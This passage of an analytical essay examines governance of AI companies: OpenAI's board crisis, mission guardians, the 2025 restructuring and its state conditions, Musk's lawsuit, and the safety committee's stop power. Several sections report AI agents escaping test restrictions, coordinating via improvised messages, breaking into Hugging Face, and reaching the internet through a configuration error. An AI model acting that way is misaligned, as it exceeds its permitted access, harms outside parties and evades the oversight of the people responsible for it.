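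Much of the directors' case against Altman came from inside management, in the memo by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. When he changed sides, the outside directors lost a vote, and probably also the colleague who could best tell them what was happening among the staff. Tasha McCauley testified in 2026 that during the crisis the directors also knew only from reports that Altman and Greg Brockman were phoning employees. The board sent staff a memo defending its decision, but a memo is much less persuasive than a call from the company's president.

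These former directors were defending a decision that had failed, so their accounts need as much caution as Altman's. According to Stokel-Walker, the independent review that the new board had promised found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. This finding is consistent with a complaint about candour but does not establish who was at fault.

Anthropic's trustees face a milder form of the same dependence. Fried and Reiter understand that the company pays the trust's modest expenses. Under the spring 2026 charter, the trustees were entitled to only five days' notice of certain major transactions, which is hardly enough time to commission an independent study of a merger.

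Management at an AI company may not know what its own systems are doing, a problem ordinary boards seldom face. Cadena 3 describes incidents in which OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and entered outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing. Even an honest chief executive could not have told the board about these incidents at the time. Kolter had not commented publicly on them when Christiano joined him, so outsiders could not tell how much the safety committee had known, or when.

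An overseer can become less dependent on management if it has a few technical staff of its own and a budget that management cannot cut. It also needs the right to question employees without their managers present, and to receive safety reports at the same time and in the same form as the chief executive. These arrangements cost very little compared with a training run. They are also easier to obtain during a transition, while the company still needs the overseer's consent, than after a dispute has begun.

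### The case against guardians who answer to nobody

Overseers whom management cannot influence may also be beyond the control of the society they are meant to serve. Fried and Reiter describe this danger in their paper on "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social purpose. Firms install these guardians to represent society because they believe investors' directors cannot be trusted to serve it. Fried and Reiter call the guardians "agents without principals" because society did not appoint them and cannot dismiss them.

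An AI company also cannot reward its guardians for doing well, because nobody knows how to pay a trustee according to how much humanity has benefited from AI. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey also has trustees who choose their successors, but their task is to keep money flowing to a school, and anybody can check whether the money arrives. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk likewise needs the business to prosper so that it can pay for research and good causes. In both cases the guardians and the investors want roughly the same thing.

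Critics usually argue that guardians in this position will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, and may hurt investors while achieving the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They call this combination "double trouble", and their leading example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

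When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board with eleven seats. Nine went to independent directors, and only a majority of those nine could remove one of them. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board looked after the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Disputes stayed private for two decades. At least one may have ended well for the mission, because the directors say they stopped Unilever from closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008.

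The dispute over the Israeli licence, which ended with the licensee holding permanent rights, became public in July 2021. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone had held $111 million of its shares.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Unilever also published disappointing results that month, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and a news report they cite linked a fall of up to 6% in the share price to rising commodity prices. New York's holding was less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion. The boycott clearly lost Unilever money and goodwill and took up management time, but nobody has separated its effect on the share price from that of the bad results.

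The directors also won promises of at least $25 million for their cause. Under a settlement in December 2022, later amended, Unilever agreed to make two payments of $2.5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups and to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. The two sides soon fought over these promises, and an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably refused the first recipients the board's chair selected. Fried and Reiter count the settlement as a cost that the guardians extracted from Unilever, but the guardians must have seen it as a partial success.

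The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took over Unilever's ice cream brands in 2025, imposed a nine-year limit on the independent directors and counted the years they had already served. This forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct, which left only the two members the owner had appointed. The former directors are contesting the changes in court. Until a court rules, it is unclear whether they ever had the security that both sides had assumed for twenty years. A term limit is sensible if the founders of an oversight body set it at the start, but an owner who can add one later can use it to remove critics.

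### Too bold or too close to management

The other failure in the paper is OpenAI's 2023 board. During the crisis, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That is a defensible reading of a nonprofit's duties, but an alarming message to investors. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to people with money at risk would have let either crisis happen, and they are probably right. But such directors would also have been less likely to stop a profitable product for the public's sake, which is what the guardians were there to do.

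If OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman over safety, they achieved the opposite of their aim when safety-minded researchers left. If they dismissed him because they could not trust what he told them, as the review suggests, the departures were a bad side effect of a botched decision. Fried and Reiter accept that the motives are uncertain but reply that the damage was the same either way.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that their evidence comes from only three companies. Two of the three arrangements broke down, which is a high rate, but that is two breakdowns in about 35 combined years of operation, 25 of them at Ben & Jerry's. Anthropic has had no such crisis, and they say they do not know whether to credit its people, its youth or the power that investors then had to end the trust. Fried has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the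 paper. Fried and Reiter thank Summers, who joined OpenAI's board in 2023, and John Morley, who helped to design Anthropic's trust, for their comments. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want someone less involved to study the same cases.

A larger problem is that overseers who do too much attract more attention than those who do too little. When a board overreaches, the result is lawsuits, resignations and a fall in the share price. When a board approves a risky product because the chief executive sounded confident, the minutes record a routine approval. Counting public disasters will therefore always make overreach look like the more common fault. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the possibility that an agreement could leave trustees without practical power even if its drafters meant well, because it is hard to resist people with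 enormous sums at stake.

For the next few years, closeness to management looks like a greater risk than overreach at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman votes on his future supervisors, most of the Foundation's directors would have to judge decisions they had made at the Group, and Anthropic's president sits on the nominations committee. Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that OpenAI's present directors will soon act as the board did in 2023, because rivals have caught up, so holding back one company would achieve less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They expect the risk of overreach to rise over decades, since nobody can predict who will succeed the guardians or what they will care about.

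Their remedy, letting a large majority of investors vote to dismiss the guardians, makes the guardians answer to the people who bear the financial cost of caution. A court or public official with less to lose could instead have the power to remove a trustee who neglects the mission or pursues it recklessly, after a hearing and with published reasons. OpenAI's Foundation already has something close to this, because the two attorneys general can apparently step in if it appoints or keeps directors who act against the mission. Fried and Reiter fear that the officials will lack the will, means or political strength to do so. A company that wanted such a check could partly meet this practical objection by agreeing, as a condition of its transition, to pay for an independent monitor who reports to the state.

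## Setting the price and conditions when a nonprofit gives up ownership

When a nonprofit gives up ownership of a business, it loses a claim on future profits and usually some control. Somebody has to decide what that claim is worth and which powers the nonprofit should keep. Officials argued mainly about the price in California's health-plan conversions. In OpenAI's conversion, the attorneys general of California and Delaware bargained over both price and control, and the terms changed twice in ten months.

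### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise enough capital. In 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit had raised $137 million in cash donations. By the end of 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors on that scale needed conventional shares and a less unusual structure.

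Under OpenAI's plan, the business would have become a public benefit corporation and run its own operations. The nonprofit would have exchanged its interest for shares, at a "fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors", and hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have become a rich foundation with no special power over the company. OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, but the founders had designed that structure to put the mission ahead of those interests.

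Investors wanted shares whose value could keep growing, which explains why the profit caps had to be removed, but not why the first plan would also have taken away the nonprofit's power over the board. OpenAI eventually let the nonprofit keep that power, and by May 2026 the company was still worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Under the first plan, the nonprofit would therefore have given up more than investors turned out to require.

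OpenAI announced no price, but in January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Page Hedley and members of two advocacy groups, puts this at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two recent valuations is used. Also in January 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her own review in October 2024.

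The campaigners' first objection was to the nonprofit losing control of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from April 2025, argued that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to build AGI, and that nonprofit control existed to stop market forces from overwhelming that mission. Removing that control, it argued, would therefore violate the directors' duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. If this is right, a larger stake for the nonprofit would not have made the plan acceptable.

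### The retreat of May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and confirmed that the profit caps would end. In a published letter to employees, Sam Altman wrote that the caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did with many strong competitors (OpenAI, 2025). He described the plan as a change of structure, not a sale.

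His argument for dropping the caps is weaker than it looks. If competition makes enormous profits unlikely, the nonprofit's claim on them was worth little, but investors also gave up little by accepting the caps. Investors may have wanted the caps removed simply because they preferred shares they understood, but people seldom press hard to remove a limit they never expect to reach. Whether or not the change was a sale, the nonprofit was exchanging one set of financial rights for another and could get too little in return.

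Not For Private Gain (2025) explained in a letter to the attorneys general why control of the board would not be enough to protect the mission. Under the old structure, the business had an operating agreement in which its duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and the nonprofit managed the business through an entity it owned. A public benefit corporation's directors only have to balance mission and profit, whether the nonprofit or investors appoint them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for preferring profit, their successors would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice.

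The change would also limit the two states' oversight. An attorney general supervises a charity's directors but has no direct authority over a public benefit corporation that puts profit first, so a state can supervise the company only as far as the charity's own powers allow. The letter asked for a certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, that put the mission above all other interests. It also asked for either strong powers for the nonprofit or some other independent means of enforcement.

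OpenAI rejected the legal case against it. Ten days after its announcement, OpenAI (2025) answered another coalition's petition in a letter to Bonta, saying that it was complying fully with its legal obligations and would continue to do so. It wrote that many of the petition's arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts", and noted that Elon Musk was pressing some of them in court.

### The terms of October 2025

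OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The table compares what the nonprofit had before, what the first plan would have left it, and what it has now.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, according to a 2023 press report | About 9% to 19%, according to press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion at closing |
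| Claim on later profits | Everything above the caps | Its share as a stockholder | Its share as a stockholder, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |
| Priority of the mission | Ahead of profit in every decision | Balanced against profit | The only consideration on safety and security, balanced against profit elsewhere |
| Power over directors | Full control of management | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints all directors and can remove any of them |
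| AGI, if OpenAI builds it | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Both judgements are reasonable. The nonprofit has much more than the December plan would have given it but, apart from its larger stake, less than it held before anyone proposed a change. Anyone judging a transition should compare the final terms with the nonprofit's existing rights, because comparing them with the first proposal lets its promoters win approval by asking for far too much and then conceding part of it.

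The new rule on the mission's priority depends heavily on what counts as safety and security. Holding back a model that can break into computer systems clearly counts, but lobbying against a safety law might not, and Not For Private Gain describes it as unfortunate that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying. The states' terms include everything the Foundation's safety committee decides. But as Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar, the company's certificate does not define "safety and security". If the Group's directors classify a decision as commercial, they may weigh stockholders' returns, so the classification can determine the outcome.

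The company also adopted the *OpenAI Charter*, a statement of principles from the nonprofit's early years. In it, OpenAI promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company.

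### The 26% stake and the Class N shares

The Foundation holds two kinds of shares in OpenAI Group. Its ordinary shares make up the 26% stake and rise and fall in value with other shareholders' shares. Its Class N shares let it appoint and remove directors. Bracy and Aguilar emphasise that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board.

The separation has advantages. OpenAI can issue new ordinary shares to raise capital without weakening the Foundation's control of the board. The Foundation, which has promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI's risks, can sell shares to fund that work. Selling would also make its directors less dependent on the company's profits. But stockholders would then have a board chosen by an organisation that loses nothing when the share price falls, which is the arrangement Fried and Reiter warn about.

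OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the Foundation's written approval before the Group changes its mission, sells the company or a material part of its assets, or issues more Class N shares. The Group needs the same approval to issue most new shares that carry a vote on directors and to make any amendment that specifically harms the Class N shares. These approvals protect the Foundation against the Group and its investors, but they do not protect the mission against the Foundation's own directors. Under the memorandum, the Foundation controls the Group "so long as" it holds Class N shares, and its board alone decides whether to give them up.

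Special voting shares can also entrench insiders. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk, and that companies often use them to protect founders' power. The group argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the business, the Class N shares mainly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. Such loyalty is a serious possibility because most of the directors also sit on the company's board.

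Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, although Altman's reinstatement days later supports Weissman's worry about the future.

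The Foundation's right to more shares is a *warrant*, a contract to receive equity later on set terms. It pays out after 15 years if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold, and the higher the price is then, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI has not disclosed how many. The condition depends on the price per share, so if the company doubled its number of shares, its total value would have to rise more than twentyfold. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

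### What the old claim might have been worth

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the value of what the nonprofit gave up, because the company has not disclosed the details of its profit caps. An example with invented terms can still show what that value depends on.

Suppose a company's value, V, is the total profit it will ever pay out. Under the old structure, the nonprofit receives 2% of payouts until they reach a level K, at which everyone else hits their caps, and all the profits after that. Its claim is worth 0.02V if V is below K, and 0.02K + (V − K) if V is above K. Under the new structure, it receives 0.26V. Let K be $2 trillion, and ignore the warrant, the sale of new shares and the delay before profits are paid out.

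| Invented example | Company worth $500 billion | Company worth $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Old claim: 2%, then everything above the caps | $10 billion | $3.04 trillion |
| New claim: 26% | $130 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| Gain or loss for the nonprofit | Gains $120 billion | Loses $1.74 trillion |

The lower value is roughly what OpenAI was worth at closing, and at that value the nonprofit does far better with 26% than with its old claim. The old claim becomes more valuable once the company is worth more than $2.65 trillion in this example, which is about a third more than K. It worked like an insurance policy for the public because it paid little in ordinary times and a great deal if one company captured a large part of the world economy. In the high-value case, the $1.74 trillion that the nonprofit loses goes to investors and staff.

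Whether the exchange is fair therefore depends mostly on how likely the high value is. If the high value has a 5% chance and the low value 95%, the old claim is worth $161.5 billion on average and the new one $188.5 billion, so the nonprofit gains $27 billion. If the high value has a 10% chance, the old claim is worth $313 billion and the new one $247 billion, so the nonprofit loses $66 billion. The two claims are worth the same when the chance of the high value is about 6.5%.

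Nobody can measure whether the chance of such an event is 5% or 10%, so a valuer who wanted to please the board could choose 5% in good conscience, which would make the exchange look generous. The hidden terms matter just as much. If the caps took effect only at $4 trillion, the old claim would pay $1.08 trillion in the high-value case, and the 26% stake would be better at both values.

A valuer should therefore answer to someone who does not need the deal to close, and should publish the assumptions along with the result. Not For Private Gain suggests valuing the old claim with the financial projections that OpenAI has shown to investors. A company should not be able to use lower profit forecasts when it pays its charity than when it sells shares.

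### The dispute over the valuation

Critics complain that the conversion had no independent valuation, and Bracy and Aguilar list a "valuation problem" among the company's unresolved risks. The public record does not support the strongest form of the complaint. OpenAI says independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis and independent lawyers to advise her, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One of her stated aims was fair financial treatment for the nonprofit.

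But neither her announcement nor California's memorandum states the value of the rights the nonprofit surrendered. In agreeing not to object, California relied on several assurances from OpenAI, including that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Bonta also had advisers and may have tested that assurance thoroughly, but the public cannot tell because it has seen neither the terms of the caps nor the size of the warrant. The critics have a stronger case when they ask OpenAI and the states to publish their valuations.

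Some critics thought no stake could be enough. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen urged both officials to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. On this view, the state should rescue charitable assets from an organisation that no longer acted like a charity.

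OpenAI's defenders point to how much the nonprofit now owns. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the business had generated around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. That is more than a thousand times the cash the nonprofit had received in donations. The figure is strong evidence against the claim that the business left the charity with nothing. It is weaker evidence that the charity got a fair price in the 2025 exchange, because a charity can become very rich and still receive less than its old rights were worth.

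### The attorneys general's conditions

Bonta and Jennings did not formally approve the restructuring. They agreed not to object to it, on conditions that Not For Private Gain counts as 20 concessions. Besides the Foundation's control of the board and the rule about safety decisions, and a Foundation committee's power to halt a release, the main ones are these:

- The Group has the same mission as the Foundation and must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards it.
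- The Foundation gives California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the Group's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
- California can hire experts to review those transactions and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation.
- The Group gives the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
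- Senior managers of the Group are available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- Directors who serve on both boards take annual training in the duties they owe to each.

Some of these conditions are stronger than they sound. The 21 days begin only when the state has all the material facts, so OpenAI cannot use them up with an incomplete notice. Because the Foundation has a right to free services, the Group cannot use fees to deprive it of technical help. The training is weaker because the Group's own chief compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers.

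The biggest weakness is that California receives notice but has no right to refuse. If the Foundation decided to give up control of the Group, Attorney General Bonta's office would have three weeks to study the transaction and go to court under its general powers over charities. Requiring the state's prior consent would have put the burden on OpenAI instead. The state might not have won that requirement, because it would have given an elected official a permanent veto over OpenAI's sale. A longer notice period, perhaps six months for a change of control, would have been a more modest request.

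### Who can enforce the conditions, and who can change them

Few parties other than California and Delaware can enforce the conditions on OpenAI. California can take a breach of its memorandum with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

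| Term | Who can act on a breach, besides the two states | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the Group's directors | The Foundation | It gives up its Class N shares or consents to an amendment, with notice to California |
| Group directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation, by replacing directors, and in principle large stockholders | The Foundation approves an amendment in writing |
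| The Foundation's safety committee must approve certain actions | The Foundation, under a contract with the Group | The Foundation and the Group amend the contract and send California the new version |
| Notices to California and meetings with its officials | Nobody | OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing |

The Foundation's board has a role in every change on this list. Stockholder lawsuits are unlikely to replace that role. Not For Private Gain noted in May 2025 that there was no reported case of stockholders enforcing a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission, more than a decade after the law created this type of company.

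The memorandum has no clause on amendment. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, but the two sides could presumably agree to weaken or cancel it. They would not have to hold a hearing or tell the public first. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor may care less about the agreement or may have heard less from the people who fought for it.

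California also has an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. According to the memorandum, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits, and OpenAI commits in it to keeping both headquarters there. A company that can threaten to leave has some influence over the official who supervises it, and this influence will grow with the company's payroll, though nothing suggests that Bonta traded safety for jobs.

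A small difference between Delaware's and California's terms may show how closely the states are watching. Delaware requires at least two Foundation directors to be off the Group's board within a year of the restructuring. California also requires one of the two to be a "current" Foundation director. Paul Christiano, who was appointed to the Foundation's board in 2026 but not to the Group's, meets Delaware's requirement. He may not meet California's, because "current" could mean already serving in October 2025. The difference is probably harmless in his case, but if Bonta decides to overlook it, no one else can ask the court in San Francisco to interpret the memorandum.

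Anyone drafting similar conditions could fix several of these problems easily. The agreement could require OpenAI and the state to publish any proposed amendment for comment, and could let a court approve it. It could also name a second enforcer, such as a charity with no funding from the company, that may sue if the state does not. The company would reasonably want protection against frivolous suits, so the agreement could require the second enforcer to get a judge's permission before suing.

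### Musk v. OpenAI

The only private lawsuit to undo the conversion failed, and the court never ruled on whether the conversion was lawful. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He alleged that OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He asked for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. He also sought to reverse the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

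On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The law allows three years for a claim about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported that any harm therefore had to have occurred after cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk argued that he did not understand the full extent of the change until 2023. OpenAI answered that someone so closely involved in its early work should have known much sooner.

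The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted its finding that these claims were out of time. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case, explains that under the verdict form's instructions, the jurors then had to skip the remaining questions about the claims. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk may well have had that motive, but the jury did not rule on it.

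Musk promised to appeal. According to Mondaq, by August 2026 he had not filed a notice of appeal, and the judge had not granted the separate final judgment he wanted so he could appeal immediately. The case continues with competition law claims, and the judge has appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. An appeal by Musk's company xAI that drew attention over the summer is part of a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

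The outcome shows that it can be hard for donors to challenge a conversion that happens in stages, as OpenAI's did between 2019 and 2025. They may lack proof of harm at the first step, and by the last step it may be too late to challenge the first. Musk's failure does not limit what the two states can do, but it makes their willingness to act more important.

### The open inquiry and the share listing

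California has continued to investigate OpenAI since signing the memorandum. Bracy and Aguilar's coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic members. They reported in July 2026 that the attorney general's office, responding to their public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation. The office may close it without finding wrongdoing or taking action.

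By then OpenAI had filed its first paperwork to list its shares. The coalition wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, and asked it to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks in its governance. The coalition argued that investors should know the company would be controlled by a charity legally required to put its mission above the share price. It also worried about the SEC's proposals to require less disclosure from companies that list at high valuations.

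The SEC protects investors and cannot make OpenAI keep its promises to the public. But it could help the public indirectly by making OpenAI publish the terms of the warrant and the agreements behind the safety committee's powers. Outsiders could then check claims that they now have to take on trust.

A listing would also create a large new group with a reason to resist any correction to the terms. Suppose California found that the nonprofit had received too little and asked OpenAI to issue it more shares. Before a listing, the cost would fall on the company's staff and private investors, who benefited from the exchange. Afterwards, part of it would fall on pension funds and small savers who had bought shares at a price based on the terms being final.

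## Making the power to stop usable

OpenAI's nonprofit came out of the 2025 restructuring with the power to halt a model's release through its Safety and Security Committee, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A share listing would make that power more expensive to use, because a halt would then cost the new shareholders money too.

Overseers with ample legal powers sometimes leave the strongest ones unused. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the most drastic, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as a warning for AI companies. It distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether particular people have enough knowledge,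 authority, independence and time to order the stop.

An overseer can have the legal right to stop a launch but lack the means to use it. A director who hears of a danger after the launch is too late to stop it, and one without staff has to take management's word that a model is safe. Directors may also keep quiet if management's friends can remove them. If no one has ever given an order to stop, it is also uncertain who would carry it out.

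### How a release reaches the committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, management decides before the committee does.

1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking. A *High* capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a *Critical* one could open new routes. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and even during the development of a Critical one.
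2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, as OpenAI explained when it revised the framework.
3. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. Stokel-Walker writes that this final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative.
4. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and can require more safeguards or halt the release.

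It is unclear how routinely a release reaches the fourth step. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee oversees major releases and can delay them until it is satisfied. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, through a contract between the Foundation and the Group. But in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote only that the advisory group and the committee may look at such decisions. An approval right would block a release until the committee said yes, whereas a committee that only may look at a release can let it go ahead by saying nothing.

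By the time a model reaches the committee, chief executive Sam Altman has decided to release it, staff have prepared the launch, and customers may be expecting it. To stop the release, the committee's members have to overrule Altman, who sits with them on the Foundation's board. They would find it easier to set conditions months earlier, before anyone had chosen a launch date.

The committee has nevertheless used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging in a review that was otherwise critical of OpenAI. Two formal requests are not necessarily few, since Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that bank supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for every use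 of the strongest. A well-timed question can have much the same effect as a veto. It is less clear what would happen if management refused a request, because apparently it never has.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It has not published the contract behind the approval right or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked for both documents, and for confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a share listing.

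### What the committee needed in the summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved models that OpenAI was still testing, so a power to halt releases would not have been enough to prevent it. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, and it could probably have demanded changes to the tests if it had known about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

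- 12 May: Agents in tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate begin exchanging messages on an improvised board. Some staff notice that month but do not grasp what it means.
- 27 June: OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and advise that they need not stop it.
- 4 July: Agents crash an internal server. The company patches it and resumes the evaluations three days later.
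- Mid-July: About 700 agents take part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, which discloses the break-in on 16 July.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible.

Ten weeks passed between the first messages and the announcement, and employees decided at least twice in that time to carry on. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about those decisions. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, which is useful but comes after the damage.

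Kolter has good formal access to information. Under California's memorandum he can attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information the Group's directors receive. But this access helps only once a warning reaches the Group's board, and if an engineer classes an incident as minor, neither board hears of it. A fixed trigger for reporting would work better. For example, OpenAI could report every escape from a test environment to the committee's chair within a day, whether or not staff thought it serious. Most of the reports would be trivial, so somebody would have to sort them.

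The committee may not have anybody to do the sorting. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain, which campaigns against the restructuring, found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive. It may have oversight staff it hasn't announced. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". A board with that view is unlikely to hire many safety analysts for the nonprofit.

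If the shortage is real, the Foundation can end it by itself. It can insist that the Group lend it employees free of charge, although they would eventually return to managers who set their pay. It can also hire its own specialists. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, and one ten-thousandth of that would pay twenty specialists a million dollars each for a year.

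Without its own analysts, the committee depends on company teams that management can reorganise. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI said the team still existed. The committee should have been able to tell the public within a day which account was correct, though it may have settled the question privately.

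The committee's powers are better protected than its members. The Foundation must give California advance notice before it materially changes the committee's authority. The memorandum does not require notice for replacing the chair, as long as the successor is also not on the Group's board. The Foundation's directors would presumably make that decision, and most of them also sit on the Group's board. The states could ask for notice and written reasons whenever a member leaves the committee before the end of a term. Members could still be removed, but it would be hard to present a dismissal shortly after a veto as routine.

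### Who ordered the pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models twice in the months after the break-in. In August it paused reinforcement-learning training meant for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

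OpenAI presented these as company decisions, and no public account names the person or body that made them. Executives explained them. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said of the August pause that work would stay blocked for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The committee may have demanded any of these steps, approved them, or learned of them afterwards. The only interventions by an overseer that we know of are the delays Kolter described in his testimony, which came before the break-in.

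The pauses count in management's favour because they were expensive, and critics who expect companies always to put profit first have to explain them. But managers who can stop work on their own authority can also restart it without anyone else's approval. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, before it had finished rewriting the framework that was supposed to set the safeguards for a Critical model. An overseer could have asked who had checked that the new safeguards worked, and the answer would be more useful to the public than the announcement of the pause.

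### Testing the stop before a crisis

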